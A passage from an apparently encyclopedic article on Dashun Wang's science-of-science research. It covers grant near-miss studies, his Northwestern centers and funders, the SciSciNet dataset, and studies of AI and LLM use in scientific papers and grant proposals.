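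The researchers estimated that a near miss led to a 12.6 percent chance of permanently disappearing from the NIH system over the next ten years. But the near-miss applicants who stayed did better than the narrow winners who stayed. Over the first five years, 16.1 percent of their papers were hits, ranking in the top 5 percent by citations for their field and year, compared with 13.3 percent for the narrow winners. The two groups published about the same number of papers per person, even though the near-miss applicants received $0.29 million less from the NIH in those years. The result surprised the researchers, according to Northwestern University's *Science proves that what doesn’t kill you makes you stronger* (2019).

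Wang and colleagues tested whether the near misses did better only because rejection had driven out the weaker scientists. They removed narrow winners from the comparison until both groups had lost the same share of people, choosing those with the fewest hits and the most papers so that the remaining winners would look as good as possible. The near misses still did better. The researchers concluded that selection could explain only part of the gap, and suggested that failure had taught the survivors something or made them work harder.

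A Dutch study from the year before, *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018), compared recent PhDs just above and below the cutoff for an early-career grant of €250,000. The "Matthew effect" is the tendency of success to bring more success. Over the next eight years, the narrow winners received about €180,000 more in later grants than the near misses. They were also more likely to win a midcareer grant (26 percent against 10) and to become full professors (28 percent against 19). Part of the reason was that more of them applied for the midcareer grant (59 percent against 40).

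These findings are compatible with the NIH study because the two teams measured different things. Bol and his co-authors followed money and jobs for everyone who had applied, including people who gave up on later grants, while the NIH study mainly compared citations to papers by people who had stayed in the system. One applicant who misses out can lose the chance of a professorship while another goes on to write excellent papers. The studies are harder to reconcile on citations. Bol and his co-authors found no jump at the cutoff in either direction, which does not fit easily with the idea that failure generally makes people better scientists.

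Traag, Brady and colleagues (2025) repeated both studies with more than 100,000 applications to six funders in Europe and North America. They confirmed the Matthew effect and found that, among people who applied again, near misses had higher citation impact than narrow winners. The difference disappeared when they included people who never reapplied. *Largest study of its kind*, from the Research on Research Institute (RoRI), which ran the project, attributes the gap to selection, because rejected scientists are more likely to reapply if their research has gone well in the meantime.

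If that is right, the NIH team's removal test was not strict enough. In a hypothetical example with 100 people in each group, the 60 near misses whose recent papers did best apply again, while 72 winners apply again for reasons unrelated to their papers. Removing the 12 weakest winners leaves 60 people in each group, but the near misses are the best 60 out of 100, while the winners are the best 60 out of a random 72. The near misses will therefore look stronger even if they learned nothing from rejection.

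Selection is now the more likely explanation, though the replication used average citations instead of hit papers and couldn't follow applicants from one funder to another. In the NIH study, Wang and colleagues wrote that their results were no reason to put obstacles in the way of young scientists.

### Athletes and repeated failure

In 2025, Dashun Wang, Yang Wang, Uzzi, Suman Kalyan Maity and others studied the same question in sports in *Early career setback and future achievement in professional sports*. They compared young track and field athletes who won bronze medals with those who finished just off the podium, and also studied a second sport setting. Past results generally predicted later ones, but those who narrowly lost could go on to outperform those who had beaten them. Times and distances measure performance better than citations do, but athletes quit too, so selection could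 also play a part here.

Wang's other 2019 *Nature* paper, *Quantifying dynamics of failure across science, startups, and security*, is about people who fail repeatedly. He wrote it with Evans, Yang Wang and Yian Yin, the first author, who has since been his co-author on several other studies. They examined grant applications, new companies and attacks by terrorist groups. Their model treats each attempt as a set of parts, such as the sections of a grant proposal, and assumes that people can either reuse a part from an earlier attempt or make a new one. If the number of past attempts they draw on is below a certain threshold, they keep starting over and hardly improve, while above it their attempts get better and come faster. A small difference in how people learn can therefore separate those who eventually succeed from those who don't, even if both groups try many times. Consistent with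 this, the two groups' performance in the data diverged between early and later failures. But the researchers inferred the learning from the pattern of attempts and did not observe it directly, and a person with more money or better colleagues might also improve faster and try again sooner.

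## The Center for Science of Science and Innovation and its research on AI

The Center for Science of Science and Innovation (CSSI) opened at Kellogg on September 19, 2019, with Wang as director. According to Northwestern Engineering's *New Center Aims to Improve the Pursuit of Scientific Discovery* (2019), it aimed to find the patterns behind scientific discovery, which could change how institutions fund research, develop scientists and reward good work. Luis Amaral, a professor of chemical and biological engineering, joined Wang in the center's leadership, and Benjamin Jones, the economist who worked on the near-miss study, sat on its advisory board. Lu Liu and Yian Yin, who were first authors on the papers on hot streaks and repeated failure, were among the first to work on projects at CSSI.

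Ten researchers worked at the center that fall, according to North by Northwestern's *New Kellogg center seeks to uncover the science of science itself*. By November 2026 Wang listed 23 people in his group, most of them postdoctoral fellows or research assistant professors. Wang is a physicist, but only one of the profiles mentions a doctorate in physics. Three members are political scientists, and others trained in finance, informatics or media studies. Yin is now an assistant professor at Cornell, and Chaoming Song, who worked with Wang on the citation model, was a visiting professor at Kellogg in 2025–26.

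Political scientists at the center have broadened its research. One of them, Alexander Furnas, studies how policymakers find and use expert knowledge. He and Wang published two papers in *Science* in 2025 on partisan differences in the United States, one about science funding and the other about the use of science in policy.

### Funders and two larger institutes

The Department of Defense was the center's largest early backer. Wang was one of 12 researchers its Minerva program chose from about 175 applicants, according to Kellogg School of Management's *The Future of CSSI*. His $5 million award ran from 2019 to 2024. The other 14 grants in his 2024 curriculum vitae that started in 2019 or later total about $3.2 million. Wang was lead investigator on the Minerva award, which suggests that he shared the money with other teams, so the center's portion may have been much smaller.

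The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation gave Wang three grants totaling $1 million for research on how funding schemes affect scientific progress, a project on virtual reality in scientific teams, and an annual international conference meant to bring together a scattered community. In its description of the grant, the foundation argued that the field could not progress without common standards and shared data.

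Two much larger gifts followed. In September 2023 Kellogg announced the Ryan Institute on Complexity, funded by $25 million from the family foundation of Patrick Ryan, founder of the insurance company Aon. Wang, Jones and the sociologist Brian Uzzi lead it. Kellogg School of Management (2023) listed social networks, invention and partnerships between people and machines as the institute's first subjects. The school also planned a doctoral training program in complexity, which it called the first in any business school.

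The Northwestern Innovation Institute opened in February 2025 with another $25 million, from the Future Wanxiang Foundation. Pin Ni, who leads the foundation, is president of Wanxiang America Corporation and a Northwestern trustee. The foundation had already given Wang $250,000 in 2021 and $300,000 in 2022 as part of a project to measure innovation at Northwestern. Wang directs the new institute, and Alicia Loffler, who founded the university's Innovation and New Ventures Office, is executive director.

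This institute has a more practical aim than CSSI. It collects data on inventions, patents, licenses, revenues and grants from many universities, and plans to build models that help leaders decide which people and ideas to invest in. Wang told Kellogg School of Management (2025) that the returns would be "immense" if research and development became even five percent more efficient. He also leads a $20 million National Science Foundation (NSF) grant, with eight co-investigators from Kellogg and the engineering school, that pays for more partner institutions and larger datasets. It is unclear whether such models can find the best investments. The citation model worked for most papers but failed on those that were slow to gain citations, which included many of the most important ones, and a university looking for its next big invention has the same problem.

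### A dataset and two tools

CSSI's main contribution to the shared data that Sloan wanted is SciSciNet, a free dataset. Lin, Yin and colleagues (2023) built it from the Microsoft Academic Graph, a database of scientific literature that Microsoft closed at the end of 2021.

The researchers began with 270.7 million records. They removed patents and poorly documented items, set retracted papers aside, and merged different versions of the same work. That left 134 million publications connected by 1.59 billion citations. They linked these publications to the NIH and NSF grants that funded them, and to the patents, clinical trials, news stories and tweets that refer to them. Anyone can now find out, for instance, which NIH grants led to papers that inventors later cited in patents, without spending months matching records.

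SciSciNet also contains ready-made scores, including each paper's disruption index and its immediacy, longevity and ultimate impact under the 2013 citation model. Lin and his coauthors tested the dataset for internal consistency, compared it with other databases and used it to reproduce well-known findings. Researchers who use the ready-made scores save work, but they also adopt the choices of the people who made them. The disruption scores follow the definition in Wang's 2019 paper on team size, a definition his critics dispute, but the dataset includes the citation links needed to calculate a different score.

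InnovationInsights is a tool for universities that want to find research with commercial potential. One clue is when patents cite a university's papers. If companies' patents keep citing a chemist who has never patented anything, her university may have overlooked an invention. Yifang Wang, Yifan Qian and colleagues presented the tool in a 2023 paper as a visual way to explore science and technology together. The paper won a best-paper award, according to Wang. The Northwestern Innovation Institute has since launched an expanded version that uses AI. The award suggests that data visualization specialists liked the design, but it matters more to a university whether the tool finds inventions its own staff would have missed.

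In December 2025, *Nature Computational Science* published a paper on SciSciGPT, an AI research assistant for the science of science. The first author was Erzhuo Shao, a doctoral student in engineering. In a companion article, he and Wang described their goal as a "domain-grounded" collaborator, meaning an assistant built around the knowledge of one field. Such a tool could let a sociologist with little programming experience work with datasets as large as SciSciNet, although the sociologist would still need enough knowledge to notice a bad analysis. Wang has also written with Eddie Yang about how disagreement among LLMs affects science. If two models classify the same papers differently, a finding may depend on which one the researcher used.

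### AI in research before ChatGPT

Wang worked on AI well before it became a common research tool. In 2019 he co-wrote papers on AI's effects on labor and on citation patterns in AI research, and in 2020 he and three colleagues filed an invention disclosure for producing papers with AI. He conducted his first broad study of AI's role in science with Jian Gao, then a research assistant professor at CSSI.

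Gao and Wang (2024), in *Quantifying the use and potential benefits of artificial intelligence in scientific research*, analyzed 74.6 million publications from 1960 to 2019 and 7.1 million U.S. patents. They first measured how much each field already used AI. They collected two- and three-word phrases such as "deep learning" from the titles and abstracts of AI papers, and counted how often the same phrases appeared in other fields. A field's direct-use score is

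S_D = Σ gᵢ · aᵢ

where gᵢ is how often phrase i appears per paper in the field that year, and aᵢ is how often it appears per paper in AI research up to then. Suppose "deep learning" appears 0.5 times per AI paper and 0.02 times per biology paper, and "neural network" appears 0.2 and 0.01 times. Biology's score is 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.01, or 1.2 percent. The actual score for computer science rose from 0.5 percent in 2000 to 1.3 percent in 2019.

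The second score estimates how much a field could benefit from AI. Gao and Wang took pairs of verbs and nouns, such as "detect object", from the titles of AI papers and patents as a list of things AI can do. They took the same kind of pairs from each field's titles as a list of its tasks, and reduced the weight of very common pairs in both. The score is the overlap between the two lists:

S_P = Σ tᵢ · cᵢ / Σ cᵢ²

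Here tᵢ is the weight of pair i among the field's tasks and cᵢ is its weight among AI's capabilities. A field with the same mix of tasks as AI research would score 1. The score is a rough guide, since a title describes little of the daily work behind a paper, and biologists and computer scientists may mean different things by "detect".

AI use rose in many disciplines, most sharply after 2015. Gao and Wang recalculated the scores using the AI phrases as they stood in 2015 to find out how much of the recent rise came from new methods. The actual 2019 scores were 22 percent higher on average, so researchers were adopting new techniques as well as making more use of old ones. AI's potential benefit was spread more evenly across disciplines than its current use, and almost every discipline had some subfields with high scores.

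In 18 of 19 disciplines, papers that mentioned AI were more likely than others to be among the most cited 5 percent for their field and year. On average they were 1.8 times as likely. This doesn't show that AI made the research better, because AI was a fashionable subject by 2019 and well-funded laboratories may have adopted it first. The advantage in citations from other disciplines was much smaller, about 7 percent on average, and appeared in only 11 disciplines.

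Gao and Wang also examined whether training in AI kept pace with its use across disciplines. They measured training by the share of AI papers among the readings on 4.2 million university syllabi. Disciplines that used AI more also taught it more, with a correlation of 0.69. Without computer science, mathematics and engineering, the correlation fell to 0.49 and was no longer statistically significant. The correlation between training and AI's potential benefit to a discipline also fell, to 0.26. The researchers concluded that the training in most disciplines did not match what those disciplines could gain from AI.

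This is fairly weak evidence of a shortage. Only 14 disciplines remained in the smaller comparison, too few for a correlation of 0.49 to reach significance. A correlation also can't show whether disciplines teach enough, since it would be perfect even if every discipline taught exactly half of what it needed. Kellogg Insight's *AI Is Revolutionizing Science. Are Scientists Ready?* (2024) went further than the study and said that scientists in most disciplines lack the skills to use AI correctly. Gao and Wang counted readings and did not test anyone's skills. Their authorship data are more informative about how scientists coped. Outside computer science, about a third of AI papers with more than one author came from teams that combined computer scientists with experts in the subject.

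The study found lower AI scores in disciplines with larger shares of women or underrepresented minorities. This comparison is mostly between disciplines, so it mainly reflects the smaller share of women in the more technical fields. A separate analysis of careers found that researchers' rates of highly cited papers tended to rise when they took up AI, but less so for women and minorities.

The data stop at the end of 2019, almost three years before the release of ChatGPT, so the study provides very little evidence about LLMs. Adding more recent papers would only partly solve the problem, because a chemist who develops a neural network will probably mention it in the abstract, but one who asks ChatGPT to tidy her prose or fix her code probably won't. To study LLM use, researchers needed a way to detect it even when scientists didn't disclose it.

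### LLMs in grant proposals

In *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact*, Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026) looked for the use of large language models in grant proposals. Yifan Qian, a research assistant professor at CSSI, conceived the project with Wang, and the co-authors included Furnas and Shao. Two large research universities gave the team confidential access to every proposal their scientists had sent to the NSF and the NIH with a requested start date from 2021 to 2025. These included unsuccessful proposals and totaled about 1,600 for the NSF and 4,100 for the NIH. The team added the public abstracts of all 57,000 NSF and 74,000 NIH awards from the same years.

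They detected LLM text with a statistical method by Liang and colleagues. They took abstracts from 2021, before LLMs were in wide use, had GPT-3.5 rewrite them, and compared the two sets to find which words the model used more often. The method uses the words in a new abstract to estimate α, the share of its sentences that an LLM has modified. For example, if a word appears in 1 percent of human sentences and 5 percent of LLM sentences, and it appears in 1.4 percent of the sentences in a large batch of abstracts, the best estimate is that an LLM modified a tenth of the sentences in the batch. The method combines evidence from many words because a single word is a poor guide.

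The estimates were stable until late 2022 and rose sharply from 2023. Grants from 2023 onward fell into two groups, one with almost no sign of LLM use and another centered on an α of about 10 to 15 percent. That is only one or two sentences in a twelve-sentence abstract, so the estimate for any single grant is uncertain. The method also covers only the abstract and doesn't show whether a scientist used an LLM to think of the project or just to polish the summary. The main results still held when Qian and colleagues replaced GPT-3.5 with Claude, Gemini or Llama.

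They then measured each abstract's semantic distinctiveness, its average distance in meaning from all the abstracts the same agency funded the year before. To do this, they used a language model to convert each abstract into a list of numbers representing its meaning. They ranked the results within each agency and year. Abstracts with higher LLM use were less distinctive at both agencies, among proposals as well as awards. For awards, going from the 25th to the 75th percentile of LLM use was associated with a drop in distinctiveness rank of about 5 percentile points at the NSF and 4 at the NIH.

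To test whether LLMs lower distinctiveness simply by making everyone's prose sound alike, the researchers also measured the rewritten 2021 abstracts, which were about as distinctive as the originals. The measure therefore seems to respond to what a project is about and not just to its wording, which makes the lower distinctiveness much harder to dismiss as a matter of style.

At the NIH, the same increase in LLM use was associated with a chance of funding about 4 percentage points higher. The NSF data showed no significant relationship, but the sample was less than half the size, so a modest effect could have gone unnoticed. NIH awards with more LLM use also led to about 5 percent more papers, but not significantly more papers among the most cited 5 percent. NSF awards showed no significant difference in the number of papers. The publication results cover only the first year or two after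 an award, which is very early to judge a project's best work.

All these figures are correlations, but Qian and his co-authors compared each scientist's proposals with others by the same scientist, so lasting differences in talent or reputation can't explain the results. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists’ Impact but Contract Science’s Focus*, also found that AI narrowed the range of research. Scientists in that study who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, according to AAP News' *AI is boosting scientific careers but shrinking studies*. But productive scientists may also be quicker to try new tools, which would account for some of the difference.

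Comparing scientists with themselves cannot establish causation, because they choose when to use an LLM. A biologist might let ChatGPT draft a routine proposal that continues her current project, and write a riskier one herself. The routine proposal would resemble earlier awards, have a better chance of NIH funding and lead to a steady supply of ordinary papers, even if the LLM had no effect. Qian and colleagues raise this possibility and don't claim that LLMs caused the differences.

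Qian and his co-authors suggest that LLMs may so far have helped scientists more with describing research than with carrying it out. NIH reviewers may also favor safe, workable projects that an LLM can help present in the expected form, but the researchers call their explanations for the difference between the agencies speculative. The NIH had already announced in July 2025 that it would not treat applications "substantially developed by AI" as the applicants' original work, and the NSF had encouraged scientists to disclose their use of LLMs. The researchers disclosed using GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 to improve the language of their own paper.

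### Wang's views on AI

Wang is optimistic about AI in science despite these findings. In a March 2026 essay in *Nature*, he called AI agents, which can carry out multi-step tasks, "aeroplanes for the mind". According to the Northwestern Innovation Institute's summary, he argues that agents can expand the scale and scope of research but that human oversight and collaboration remain important. In the interview about his Lagrange Prize, he called the pull toward conformity "a real risk" but said it was no argument against using AI. He wants funders to leave room for ideas that look unfamiliar or risky. That would be sensible even if LLMs turn out not to cause the conformity, since a funder that keeps choosing projects like last year's will miss new directions.

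*Beyond Better Ideas*, a study from October 2026, reports that working with AI did not necessarily produce better research ideas than working with another person. AI judges could also favor AI-assisted proposals that human judges rated about the same as the others. If funders use AI for some of their reviewing, they could end up rewarding scientists for using it, which would make it harder to protect the room Wang wants for unusual ideas.

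He has also argued that scientific awards should change, in an October 2025 piece in *Nature* titled "Prizes Must Recognize Machine Contributions". A prize committee would first have to establish what the machine contributed, which the grant study shows can be difficult. The researchers could estimate how many sentences an LLM had modified, but could not tell who or what had come up with the idea.
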